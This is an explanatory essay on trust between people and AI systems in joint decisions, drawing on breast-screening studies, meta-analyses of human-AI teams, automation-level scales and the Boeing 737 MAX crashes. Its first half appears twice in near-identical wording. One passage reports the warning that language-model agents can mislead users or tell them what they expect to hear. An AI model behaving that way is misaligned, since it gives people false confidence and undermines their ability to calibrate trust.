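# Trust between people and AI systems in joint decisions, and what goes wrong when it is misused or neglected

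## What trust is, and how it bears on conflict between people and an AI system

Researchers who study trust between people and AI systems ask how far each should rely on the other in joint decisions, such as how readily a doctor should act on a program's warning or how closely a pilot should watch the autopilot. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) dates the start of extensive research to 1987, when Muir published a model of how a person's trust in a computer decision aid could come to match the aid's quality. Operators in those years often accepted computer advice that was clearly wrong. In other cases they ignored control systems that were right, and accidents followed.

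Between August 2023 and February 2024, two radiologists at a German breast cancer screening unit separately read every mammogram. The unit also used Transpara, a commercial program that scores each examination from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. If either radiologist saw something suspicious, or if the program gave a 10, the two radiologists met with a programme director to decide what to do. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) describes two of the women screened. The first was 69. Neither radiologist had marked anything, but the program gave a 10. The three doctors looked again, saw a distortion in the tissue and ordered more tests, which confirmed an invasive cancer. The second was 65. One radiologist saw a suspicious mass, the other did not, and the program gave a 2. She had a triple-negative cancer, an aggressive type. The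 doctors were right to act on the program's high score for the first woman and to override its low score for the second, but they could not know beforehand in which case the program was right.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Most of this research builds on a definition from two engineers at the University of Iowa. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent can be a machine or another person. The doctors in the German unit faced both uncertainty and vulnerability, because they could not tell who was right until the test results came back, and a wrong decision could have killed a patient.

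The most widely cited alternative definition of trust, from the management scholars Mayer, Davis and Schoorman in 1995, is a willingness to be vulnerable to another party. Lee and See object that willingness is already an intention. In their account, beliefs about a system shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention to use it, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. They define trust as the attitude and reliance as the behaviour, the observable act of following advice or handing over a task. Workload, self-confidence and lack of time can all keep people's reliance on a system from matching their trust in it.

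A person can rely on a system without trusting it. The protocol in the German unit required radiologists to discuss every case that scored 10, even if they thought Transpara worthless. Lee and See describe the reverse, where operators trust an automatic controller and mean to use it but don't have time to switch it on.

Trustworthiness is how far the system deserves trust for a given task. Trust can change while trustworthiness stays the same. In one experiment that Lee and See review, people responded more slowly to an alarm after it had gone off falsely, but this effect disappeared when they heard gossip that false alarms were rarer than they really were. In another, people had more confidence in themselves than in an automatic aid, even though the researchers had modelled the aid on the participants' own performance and set it at exactly the same level.

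Mehrotra and colleagues complain that researchers often confuse appropriate trust with appropriate reliance. AuntMinnie's news report *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* covers ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial with nearly 55,000 women that ran from April 2021 to June 2022. When one radiologist alone had flagged a mammogram, the doctors at the consensus discussion recalled the woman 14.2% of the time. When the AI software alone had flagged it, they recalled her 4.6% of the time. Yet 22% of the recalls after a software-only flag turned out to be cancer, against 3.4% of those after a flag from a lone radiologist. The trial recorded reliance, so the lower recall rate doesn't prove that the doctors distrusted the software. The researchers suggested that the software may pick out signs that radiologists find harder to see, in which case even doctors who trusted it completely might look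 at the image, find nothing and send the woman home.

### What trust rests on, and how well it fits

Lee and See sort the grounds for trust into three categories. Performance is what a system does, including its record and reliability. Process is how the system works and whether that suits the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are using it for that.

The radiologists now have a local record of Transpara's performance. Their unit found 115 breast cancers among 15,356 women, and the program had given 102 of those cancers a score of 10. They know much less about its process, because the manufacturer has published only an outline of the training data. Its purpose is clear, because the manufacturer sells it to help find breast cancer and the unit used it for that.

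People use one of these grounds to infer another. They watch what a system does and guess how it works, or learn what it is for and guess how well it will perform. According to Lee and See, trust tends to be stable when it is based on several grounds and can collapse quickly when it is based on only one. They also found that trust in machines need not develop in the order usual between people, where a good record comes first and faith in the other's motives last. Operators who had read what an automatic controller was for had faith in it before they had seen it do anything.

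Purpose is the heading that fits machines least well. Between people, trust in purpose means confidence in the other's goodwill. Lee and See held that automation has no intentions and carries only those of its designers, which was a fair description of a pump controller in 2004 but is harder to apply to agents that run on large language models. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming*, warn that such agents can give people false confidence by misleading them or by too readily telling them what they expect to hear. Users might then have reason to doubt a system's aims on questions nobody has checked, even if it has a good record on the ones somebody has.

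Whatever its grounds, trust can fit its object well or badly. Lee and See separate three aspects of the fit.

- **Calibration** is the match between the level of trust and the system's actual capability. Overtrust exceeds the capability, and distrust falls short of it.
- **Resolution** is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Resolution is poor when large differences in what a system can do make only a small difference to how much people trust it.
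- **Specificity** is how closely trust attaches to a particular function of the system (functional specificity) or to its state at a particular moment (temporal specificity).

The mammograms show why even a well-calibrated overall level of trust may be too crude. Where a cancer appeared as a distortion of the tissue, without calcium deposits, the program caught 33 of 36 and the average radiologist caught 24. Where it appeared as a plain mass, the program caught 29 of 35 and the average radiologist 28. The program did worse on triple-negative cancers, catching 8 of 12 against about 10 of 12 for the average radiologist. Lehnen and colleagues call these comparisons exploratory, and with groups this small another unit might well get different numbers. If the differences hold up, a radiologist should give the program more weight on a distortion than on a mass. People seem able to make such distinctions.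 In simulated process plants, operators who saw one automatic controller fail lost trust in it but still trusted similar controllers that worked independently.

### Conflicts over facts, authority and goals

Trust can help when a person and an AI system disagree, or when people disagree about what to do with a system's output, but how much it helps depends on what the disagreement is about.

A conflict between people and an AI system can be over the facts or over who gets to decide. Whether the 69-year-old woman had cancer was a question of fact that a biopsy could settle. The German protocol settled the question of authority in advance by letting the program force a discussion but allowing only the doctors to recall a patient. Elsewhere, authority is less settled. Lou and colleagues observe that AI agents can flatten a team's hierarchy and redistribute expertise within it, and Lee and See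 mention proposals to give automation the final say when events move too fast for a person to step in.

A conflict over goals is about what the decision is for. In the German unit, adding the program as a third reader found 10 more cancers, but it also led to 149 more women being recalled for further tests and 861 more cases for the doctors to discuss. Nine of the ten were invasive cancers, all of a type that tends to grow slowly, so some of them might never have harmed the patient. Two doctors could agree about every image and still disagree about whether finding the extra cancers justified the additional recalls and discussions. The program's cut-off also reflects a judgment about goals, since whoever set it at 10 had to balance missed cancers against false alarms.

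Better trust can help most with disagreements about facts. If one side is known to be more accurate on the question at hand, the other has a reason to give way. Trust can help somewhat with disagreements about authority, because a good record is one reason to hand over a decision. But somebody also has to answer for the result, and Lou and colleagues point out that an AI system cannot be fully responsible for what it does. Trust can do little about disagreements over goals. It may clear up a mistaken suspicion that a system is working towards the wrong end, but it does not help much where the goals do differ. Lee and See cite organisational research in which efforts to build trust by proving reliability could fail because they ignored people's concerns about values. A doctor who thinks the unit recalls too many healthy women will not change her mind on learning that the program is very good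 at flagging them.

### The argument that trust reduces conflict

For conflicts over facts, then, there is a case that trust reduces conflict. It runs as follows:

1. Some conflict arises because the parties do not know who is more reliable on the question.
2. Evidence of reliability shows who should yield.
3. Yielding costs less when the party that yields can see why it should.

If all three are true, a team that gathers evidence of reliability and adjusts its trust to match will have fewer and shorter disputes.

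The claim about ignorance is modest and probably true. The Swedish trial is consistent with it. Doctors there acted less often on the software's flags, even though those flags were more often right, and the researchers suspected that radiologists in other settings would also underestimate the software. The researchers' caution about signs that are hard to see applies here too.

Evidence can show who should yield only if it is about the kind of mistake in question, because reliability is seldom a single quantity. In the German unit, the program caught 102 of the 115 cancers and the average radiologist caught 88. But the program flagged 1,223 examinations and the average radiologist 887, so a radiologist's flag was slightly more likely to mean cancer (9.9% against 8.3%). On these figures, a doctor has good reason to doubt her own all-clear when the program disagrees, but no comparable reason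 to think the program's flags are more reliable than a colleague's.

The weakest of the three claims is that a person then loses less by yielding. An experiment by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan, discussed by Lee and See, suggests one difficulty. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand over control of a pump. Some knew they were handing it to an automatic controller, while others believed they were handing it to another person, though the same controller did the work. How participants thought others saw them affected whether they delegated to the supposed person, but not whether they delegated to the machine. One explanation the researchers offered is that people share responsibility with a human partner but keep all of it when the partner is a machine. If so, a radiologist who gives way to a program still carries the blame for its mistakes. Better evidence makes those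 mistakes less likely from her point of view, but doesn't reduce the blame she carries for any that occur.

Still, people do yield to AI systems. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed German radiologists whose software could alert them to a suspicious examination. The radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts they saw, and 204 of the women concerned had breast cancer. These counts don't show whether the radiologists yielded because they had seen good evidence about the software, or how hard they found it to do so.

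A more serious objection applies even if all three premises are true. Disagreement carries information, and a team that settles a disagreement by trusting one side may lose that information. The doctors in the German unit found 115 cancers because they discussed every case that either of the two readers or the program flagged. They would have found 102 if they had let the program decide whenever it differed from the two readers, and 105 if they had let the readers decide.

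The gain depends on the readers making different mistakes, and the figures from Lehnen and colleagues suggest that they did. The average radiologist missed 23.5% of the cancers and the program missed 11.3%. If their misses were unrelated, the two together would miss 0.235 × 0.113, or about 2.7%, which is three cancers in 115. The estimate for one radiologist plus the program is four. The same calculation for two radiologists gives about six cancers, but the actual pairs missed ten. (The true numbers must be somewhat higher, since the count leaves out any cancer that all three readers missed.) So the mistakes of a radiologist and the program seem to have overlapped less than those of two radiologists. If the radiologist trusts the program enough to accept its every all-clear, their misses are no longer unrelated. The pair then misses at least the 13 cancers that the program would miss on its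 own, and the radiologist and the program never disagree about any of them.

Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, reports a test with 60 mammograms. In cases where the AI software wrongly suggested that there was no cancer, radiologists working without it had a 32% higher sensitivity than those who used it. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* covers 1,760 readings in which a person read second. The second reader missed a cancer in 45 of them. In 32 of these, the first reader had also missed it, so there was no disagreement to alert anyone. In the other 13, an AI system had correctly flagged the cancer, but the second reader dismissed the flag.

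Discussion can also close a disagreement too soon. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, a Swiss study, reviewed interval cancers, which are found between one screening round and the next. In the previous round, radiologists had noticed something and held a consensus discussion for 26.1% of these women, compared with the programme's usual rate of about 10%. The earlier doubts were informative, but the discussion had dismissed them. Not all of these decisions were mistakes, since radiologists who looked again could see no abnormality in 68.9% of the interval cancers. Still, a case that readers once disagreed about seems to deserve more suspicion than one they always agreed on, even after they have settled it.

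I take the objection to leave the argument standing in a narrower form.

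## What trust is, and how it bears on conflict between people and an AI system

Researchers who study trust between people and AI systems want to know how far each should rely on the other when they make a decision together, such as how readily a doctor should act on a program's warning or how closely a pilot should watch the autopilot. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, date the start of extensive research to 1987, when Muir published a model of how a person's trust in a computer decision aid could come to match the aid's quality. Operators in those years often accepted computer advice that was clearly wrong. At other times they ignored information from their control systems, and accidents followed.

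Breast cancer screening is a present-day example. Between August 2023 and February 2024, a German screening unit had two radiologists read every mammogram separately and also ran it through Transpara, a commercial program that scores each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. If either radiologist saw something suspicious, or the program gave a 10, the two radiologists met with a programme director to decide what to do. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske et al., 2026) describes two of the women. For the first, aged 69, neither radiologist had marked anything, but the program gave a 10. The three doctors looked again, saw a distortion in the tissue and ordered more tests, which confirmed an invasive cancer. For the second, aged 65, only one radiologist saw a suspicious mass, and the program gave a 2. She had a triple-negative cancer, an aggressive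 type. The doctors were right to act on the program's warning in the first case and to override its low score in the second, but they could not have known beforehand which score was correct.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

In a widely used definition from *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) describe trust as the attitude that an agent, either a machine or another person, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The doctors in the German unit faced both uncertainty and vulnerability, because they could not tell who was right until the test results came back, and a patient could have died if they made the wrong decision.

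The most popular definition of trust when Lee and See were writing, from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman in 1995, was a willingness to be vulnerable to another party. Lee and See object that willingness is already an intention, and they want to keep beliefs, attitudes, intentions and behaviour separate. Beliefs about a system shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention to use it, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. In their account, trust is the attitude and reliance is the behaviour, the observable act of following advice or handing over a task. Workload, self-confidence and lack of time can all affect whether trust leads to reliance.

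A person can rely on a system without trusting it. A radiologist in the German unit who thought Transpara worthless would still have had to discuss every case that scored 10, because the protocol required it. Lee and See describe the reverse, in which operators trust an automatic system and mean to use it but have no time to switch it on.

Trustworthiness is how far the system deserves to be trusted for a given task. Trust can change even when trustworthiness does not. In one experiment that Lee and See review, people responded more slowly to an alarm after it had gone off falsely, but gossip that understated how often false alarms occurred cancelled the effect. In another, participants had more confidence in themselves than in an automatic aid, even though the researchers had modelled its performance on the participants' own and set it at exactly the same level.

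Mehrotra and colleagues complain that researchers often confuse appropriate trust with appropriate reliance. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports on ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial of nearly 55,000 women that ran from April 2021 to June 2022. When only one radiologist had flagged a mammogram, the doctors at the consensus discussion recalled the woman 14.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% when only the AI software had flagged it. Yet 22% of the recalls that began with the software turned out to be cancer, against 3.4% of those that began with a lone radiologist. The trial recorded how much the doctors relied on the software, not how much they trusted it. Distrust could explain the lower recall rate, but the researchers allowed for another explanation, that the software picks out signs that a radiologist finds harder to see. Doctors who thought highly of the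 software might still look at the image, find nothing and send the woman home.

### What trust rests on, and how well it fits

Lee and See divide the grounds for trust into three categories. Performance is what a system does, including its record and reliability. Process is how the system works and whether that suits the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are using it for that.

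The radiologists using Transpara now have a local record of its performance. Their unit found 115 breast cancers among 15,356 women, and the program had correctly flagged 102 of them. They have much less evidence about its process, because the manufacturer has published only an outline of the training data. Its purpose is simple to judge, because the makers sell the program to help find breast cancer and the unit used it for that.

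People use one of these grounds to infer another, as when they watch what a system does and guess how it works, or learn what it is for and guess how well it will do. According to Lee and See, trust based on several grounds tends to be stable, while trust based on only one can collapse quickly. They also note that trust between people usually begins with a good record, with faith in the other's motives coming last, but that trust in machines can develop in a different order. Operators who had read a description of what an automatic system was for had faith in it before they had much experience of what it did.

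Purpose is the heading that fits machines least well. Between people, trust in purpose means confidence in the other's goodwill. Lee and See (2004) held that automation has no intentions of its own and carries only those of its designers. That was a fair description of a pump controller, but it is harder to apply to agents that run on large language models. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming*, warn that such agents can give people false confidence by misleading them or by catering too readily to their expectations. A system might then have a good record on the questions somebody has checked and still give its users reason to doubt its aims on the rest.

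Lee and See describe three ways in which trust, whatever its basis, can fit a system well or badly. Calibration is the match between how much a person trusts the system and what the system can actually do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capability, and distrust falls short of it. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. It is poor when large differences in capability lead to only small differences in trust. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function of the system, or to its state at a particular moment.

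A single overall level of trust, even a well-calibrated one, may be too crude for the mammograms, because the program's advantage varied with the type of cancer. Of 36 cancers that appeared as tissue distortion without calcium deposits, the program caught 33 and the average radiologist 24. Of 35 that appeared as a plain mass, the program caught 29 and the average radiologist 28. Of 12 triple-negative cancers, the program caught 8 and the average radiologist about 10. Lehnen and colleagues call these comparisons exploratory, and with groups this small another unit might well get different numbers. If the results hold up, a radiologist should give the program more weight on a distortion than on a mass. People seem able to make such distinctions. In simulated process plants, operators who saw one automatic controller fail lost trust in that controller but not in similar ones that worked independently.

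### Conflicts over facts, authority and goals

People may disagree with an AI system, or with each other about what to do with its output. Trust helps with some of these disagreements more than others, depending on what they are about.

A conflict over facts is about what is true, such as whether the 69-year-old woman had cancer, which a biopsy could settle. A conflict over authority is about who gets to decide. The German protocol settled this in advance by letting the program force a discussion but allowing only the doctors to recall a patient. Elsewhere it is less clear who decides. Lou and colleagues observe that AI agents can flatten a team's hierarchy and redistribute expertise within it, and Lee and See mention proposals to give automation the final say when events move too fast for a person to engage it.

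A conflict over goals is a disagreement about what the decision is for. In the German unit, adding the program as a third reader found 10 more cancers, but it also led to 149 more women being recalled for further tests and 861 more cases for the doctors to discuss. Nine of the ten cancers were invasive, all of a low-risk type, so some of them might never have harmed the patient. Two doctors could agree about every image and still disagree about whether finding these cancers justified the extra recalls and discussions. The software's settings matter too, because whoever set the cut-off at 10 had to balance missed cancers against false alarms.

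Better trust helps most with disagreements about facts. If both sides know which of them is more accurate on the question at hand, the other has a reason to give way. Trust can help somewhat with disagreements about authority, because a good record is one reason to hand over a decision. But somebody also has to answer for the result, and Lou and colleagues point out that an AI system cannot be fully responsible for what it does. Trust can do little about disagreements over goals, though it may clear up a mistaken suspicion that a system is working towards the wrong end. Where the goals do differ, showing that the system is reliable does not resolve the disagreement, and Lee and See cite organisational research suggesting that such demonstrations may fail to win trust if they ignore people's concerns about values. For example, a doctor who thinks the unit recalls too many women with harmless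 tumours will not change her mind on learning that the program is very good at finding them.

### The argument that trust reduces conflict

For conflicts over facts, then, there is a case that trust reduces conflict. It runs as follows:

1. Some conflict arises because the parties do not know who is more reliable on the question.
2. Evidence of reliability shows who should yield.
3. Yielding costs less when the party that yields can see why it should.

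If all three are true, a team that gathers evidence of reliability and adjusts its trust to match will have fewer and shorter disputes.

The claim about ignorance is modest and probably true. The Swedish trial fits it, because the doctors acted less often on the software's recalls even though these more often proved right. The researchers suspected that radiologists in other settings would underestimate the software in the same way. The researchers' caution about signs that are hard to see also applies here.

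The claim about evidence needs more care, because reliability is seldom a single quantity. In the German unit, the program caught 102 of the 115 cancers and the average radiologist caught 88. But the program flagged 1,223 examinations and the average radiologist 887, so a radiologist's flag was slightly more likely to mean cancer (9.9% against 8.3%). Among the women whom the doctors went on to recall, the program's flag was more likely to mean cancer (24.1% against 17.8%). Evidence can show who should yield, but only if it covers the kind of mistake in question and the stage at which someone might make it.

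The weakest of the three claims is that a person then loses less by yielding. An experiment by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan, which Lee and See discuss, suggests one problem with it. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand over control of a pump. Some knew they were handing it to an automatic controller, while others believed they were handing it to another person, though it was the same controller. Participants' beliefs about how others saw them affected whether they delegated to the supposed person, but not whether they delegated to the machine. One explanation is that people share responsibility with a human partner but keep all of it when the partner is a machine. If that is right, a radiologist who yields to a program still carries the blame for its mistakes, and better evidence that those mistakes are rare does not reduce her blame for each one.

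People do still yield to AI systems. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed German radiologists whose software could alert them to a suspicious examination. The radiologists saw alerts in 2,233 examinations and accepted them in 1,077, and 204 of the women whose alerts were accepted turned out to have breast cancer. These counts don't show whether the radiologists yielded because they had good evidence about the software, or how hard they found it to yield.

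A more serious objection accepts all three premises but holds that disagreement carries information, which a team may lose if it settles the disagreement by trusting one side. The doctors in the German unit found 115 cancers because they treated a flag from either reader or the program as worth discussing. They would have found 105 if they had ignored the program, and 102 if they had let it decide whenever it differed from the two readers.

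The gain depends on the readers making different mistakes, and a simple calculation from the figures of Lehnen and colleagues suggests that they did. The average radiologist missed 23.5% of the cancers and the program missed 11.3%. If their misses were unrelated, the two together would miss about 2.7% (0.235 × 0.113), or three cancers in 115. The estimate for one radiologist plus the program is four. For two radiologists, the same calculation gives about six cancers, but the actual pairs missed ten. (The true numbers may well all be higher, since the count leaves out any cancer that all three readers missed.) So the mistakes of a radiologist and the program seem to have overlapped less than those of two radiologists. If the radiologist trusts the program enough to accept its every all-clear, their misses are no longer unrelated. The pair then misses all 13 of the cancers that the program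 misses, with no disagreement to draw attention to them.

Something similar happens in practice. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, reports a test with 60 mammograms. When the software wrongly suggested no cancer, radiologists working without it had a 32% higher sensitivity than those who used it. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* covers 1,760 readings by a second reader, who missed a cancer in 45 of them. In 32 of the 45, the first reader had also missed it, so there was no disagreement to alert anyone to the error. In the other 13, an AI system had correctly flagged the cancer and the second reader dismissed the flag.

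Discussion can also lead people to dismiss a doubt too soon. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, researchers in Switzerland reviewed interval cancers, which are cancers found between screening rounds. In 26.1% of these cases, radiologists had noticed something in the previous round and held a consensus discussion about it, compared with a usual rate of about 10% in that programme. The earlier doubts were therefore informative, but the doctors had dismissed them, sometimes after further tests. Perhaps few of these decisions were blunders, since radiologists who looked again could see no abnormality in 68.9% of the interval cancers. Still, a case that has raised doubts seems to deserve more suspicion than one that never did, even after the readers have settled it.

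A narrower version of the argument holds. Trust that follows the evidence can make a disagreement easier to settle once the person and the AI system have both given their judgements. But if trust stops someone from forming a second judgement, it removes the conflict without correcting any error.

### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

The standard terms for what can go wrong come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997), who sorted people's dealings with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Use means that operators voluntarily switch automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead people to monitor a system badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation, often after too many false alarms. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for its effect on human performance, and it can lead to both misuse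 and disuse.

Lee and See connect this scheme to their own by saying that overtrust may lead to misuse, and distrust to disuse. The "may" is necessary because an attitude is only one of many things that affect how a person acts. For example, a radiologist who doesn't trust a poor program at all may still rely on it too much, only because the protocol requires it. Not every bad outcome counts as misuse, either. Someone who accepts advice from a system with an excellent record and is unlucky has not relied on it more than its reliability warranted.

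Parasuraman and Riley use "neglect" as another word for disuse, in which people leave a helpful system idle. People can also neglect trust itself, even while using the system every day, by not rechecking it as the system, the task or their own skills change. This leads to misuse if the system has become worse and disuse if it has become better.

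## Choosing the rule for disagreements: who has the last word and how much each judgement counts

Even a team that knows how reliable each member is needs a rule for disagreements. In the German screening unit, a flag from either radiologist or from Transpara led to a discussion, and only the doctors could recall a patient. The unit could instead have shown the program's score to one radiologist as advice, counted votes, or let the program decide alone. The simplest rule is to let either the people or the AI decide alone, which removes the disagreement and works better than one might expect.

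### Whether to combine them at all

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments to test whether a person and an AI system do better together than either does alone. The experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, and each measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together on the same task. The paper distinguishes augmentation, where the combination beats the person alone, from synergy, where it beats whichever of the two does better alone. It expresses both as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of scores around the average).

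Across 370 comparisons, the researchers found augmentation but not synergy. Combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74) but fell short of the better party alone by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39). An organisation that cared only about the measured score would, on average, have done better to use only the better of the two, but it would have needed to know which that was, and the researchers could tell only from the results.

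The average combines two opposite results. Where people were better than the AI system, the combination beat both (g = 0.46, 0.28 to 0.66). Where the AI system was better, the combination did worse than the system alone (g = −0.54, −0.71 to −0.37). One experiment in the collection shows both results. It kept the interface, the pool of participants and the AI system's accuracy (73%) the same across several tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the system, which was still below the system's own accuracy. On pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the system.

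On the hotel reviews, participants got four fewer answers right per hundred than they would have by accepting all the system's answers. On the bird pictures, they got 17 more right. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves and when to trust the system. That would explain why giving people the last word improves results most when they are already good at the task.

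Results also depended on the kind of task. Combinations showed a performance loss on decisions, where people chose from a fixed set of options (−0.27, interval −0.44 to −0.10). They may have shown a gain on creative work such as writing text or making images (0.19, interval −0.09 to 0.48), but only 34 of the comparisons involved such work. Displaying the system's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference.

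These figures are not enough to choose a rule for any particular workplace, because the results varied enormously and almost none of the variation came from chance. A single accuracy score also leaves out rare but very serious errors, and Vaccaro and colleagues accept that it may be worth keeping a person to catch those even if average accuracy falls. The AI systems all date from before the middle of 2023. Systems have improved a great deal since, so AI presumably now outperforms people on more tasks, but the old experiments cannot show whether people use the stronger systems any better.

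Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, think the conclusion is too pessimistic because the experiments gave people little chance to learn. They reviewed the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and recorded the conditions participants worked under. Participants typically did about 30 trials in one session, without practice, and never found out which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included outcome feedback, where participants learn the correct answers as they go. Berger and colleagues then estimated synergy separately for experiments with and without feedback.

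| What participants received | Comparisons | Synergy (g) | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Feedback makes an estimated difference of 0.34 (−0.01 to 0.69) across all the experiments and 0.60 (0 to 0.94) in those with explanations. The experiments without explanations showed no sign that feedback mattered. The researchers interpret this to mean that an explanation helps people only if they can find out, case by case, whether it was a good guide to the system's correctness. In three datasets that recorded every trial, participants came to side with a better AI system over time when they had informative signals to go on, but not without them.

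The evidence for this is suggestive at best. None of the experiments assigned feedback at random, so the ten papers whose experiments included it may differ from the other 64 in some way that matters more. Berger and colleagues controlled for a dozen other features of the experiments, one at a time, and the direction of the effect stayed the same each time. But both positive estimates have intervals that include zero, and the more striking one is based on 24 comparisons.

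Even if feedback works, some workplaces cannot provide much of it. A radiologist who recalls a woman for more tests learns within weeks whether she had cancer, but one who wrongly sends a woman home may not find out until the cancer causes symptoms, perhaps a year or two later and at another hospital. Radiologists therefore learn far more about their false alarms than about their misses, which are the errors a program is best placed to catch.

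Another way to avoid disagreement is to divide the task, so that the person and the system each do only the part they are better at. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend this, but only three of the experiments they found tried it. The estimate was positive (0.22), but its interval, from −0.42 to 0.87, is too wide to support any conclusion.

### Who has the last word

Almost all of these experiments tested one rule, in which the system advises and the person decides. According to Berger and colleagues, in 368 of the 370 comparisons the system only gave advice. In the other two, it acted unless the person vetoed it. The losses that Vaccaro and colleagues found therefore occurred when the person had the final say, and we can't tell from the data how other rules would have done.

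Engineers have had a scale for describing the alternatives since the 1970s. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied underwater vehicles with mechanical arms, which an operator controlled from a distance. Computers were becoming small and cheap enough to take over some of the operator's work, and the question was how much to give them. A later version of their scale appears in the FAA's *Automation*, a chapter of design rules that the US Federal Aviation Administration issued in 2003. From low to high, it has ten levels:

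1. The system gives no help.
2. It lists all the options.
3. It narrows the options down to a few.
4. It suggests one option.
5. It carries out an action if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto the action, then goes ahead.
7. It acts and then informs the person.
8. It acts and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts and informs the person only if its own program finds this necessary.
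10. It acts without involving the person at all.

Up to level 4, the person makes every decision, so whoever is responsible for the result has looked at the case and can reject advice that does not fit it. The FAA advises designers not to go beyond level 4 for decisions with high uncertainty and risk. However, somebody has to consider thousands of easy cases along with the hard ones. Within this range, a single suggestion is quicker to deal with than a list, but a list shows the alternatives.

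Levels 5 and 6 differ in what happens if nobody responds. When the operator is busy or asleep, a Level 5 system, which needs approval, does nothing, while a Level 6 system, which allows a veto, goes ahead. Approval is the better rule where a wrong action would do more harm than a delay, and a veto is better where the delay would do more harm. A veto is meaningless if the time allowed is too short for the person to judge the case.

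From level 7 upwards, the person can only deal with the consequences. Designers can justify this where mistakes are so minor that checking every case isn't worth the effort, or where events move too fast for a person. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) gives an example of fast-moving events in automatic emergency braking, which can activate itself and override the driver when time is critical. The FAA makes the same exception in its rule that users should always be able to override automation unless they have no time to make a decision. Even then, there is a reason to prefer level 7 to the levels above it, because people who never hear what the system did have no evidence for adjusting their trust.

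A single scale is too simple for many real arrangements. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore rates automation separately for four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Transpara analysed mammograms on its own but could not even order a second X-ray. It could, however, make three doctors look at a case again, a power that neither version of the scale describes. Under the paper's approach, a designer first asks how a given level of automation would affect the people who work with it, then how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of its mistakes would be.

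A person and a system can also hold authority together. Sheridan and Verplank distinguished sharing control, where both work on a task at the same time, from trading it, where they take turns. In one form of shared driving, a motor gently turns the steering wheel in the direction the automation has computed. The driver can feel this and push against it, and so notices a disagreement immediately. When control is traded, the driver hands over the steering completely and has to notice when to take it back. De Winter and colleagues debated which is better for driving. They began on opposite sides and ended by agreeing that sharing works better in moderately complex surroundings and trading in simple ones. Their conclusion is more informed opinion than measurement, since few experiments had compared the two directly.

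Research on levels of automation may be a poor guide to real workplaces. The human factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning want it to move from constrained, artificial situations to the problems faced by designers of real operating environments. They also accept that models based on how people process information may not describe what operators do in complex systems. Accidents involve real operators, although they are a poor substitute for experiments.

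### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing equipped the 737 MAX with a program called MCAS, which moved part of the tail to push the aircraft's nose down when a sensor showed the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. MCAS used no machine learning, but it could act against the pilots, so it still needed a rule for disagreements.

The aircraft carried two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On 29 October 2018, the sensor in use on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees too high, so MCAS pushed the nose down. The captain brought it back up with a switch on his control column, and a few seconds after he let go, MCAS pushed it down again. The pilots countered MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

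Formally, the pilots had the last word throughout. They could have used two switches beside the throttles to cut power to the motor that moved the tail. Another crew had done so the evening before, when the same aircraft developed the same fault, and had landed safely. But Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manual, and neither crew knew it existed. The pilots of flight 610 would have had to work out from many contradictory warnings that a program was counteracting their inputs, and which switches would stop it.

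After the crash, Boeing and the FAA reminded airlines of the switches. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 used them on 10 March 2019, but by then the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the backup wheel by hand. They appear to have switched the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died.

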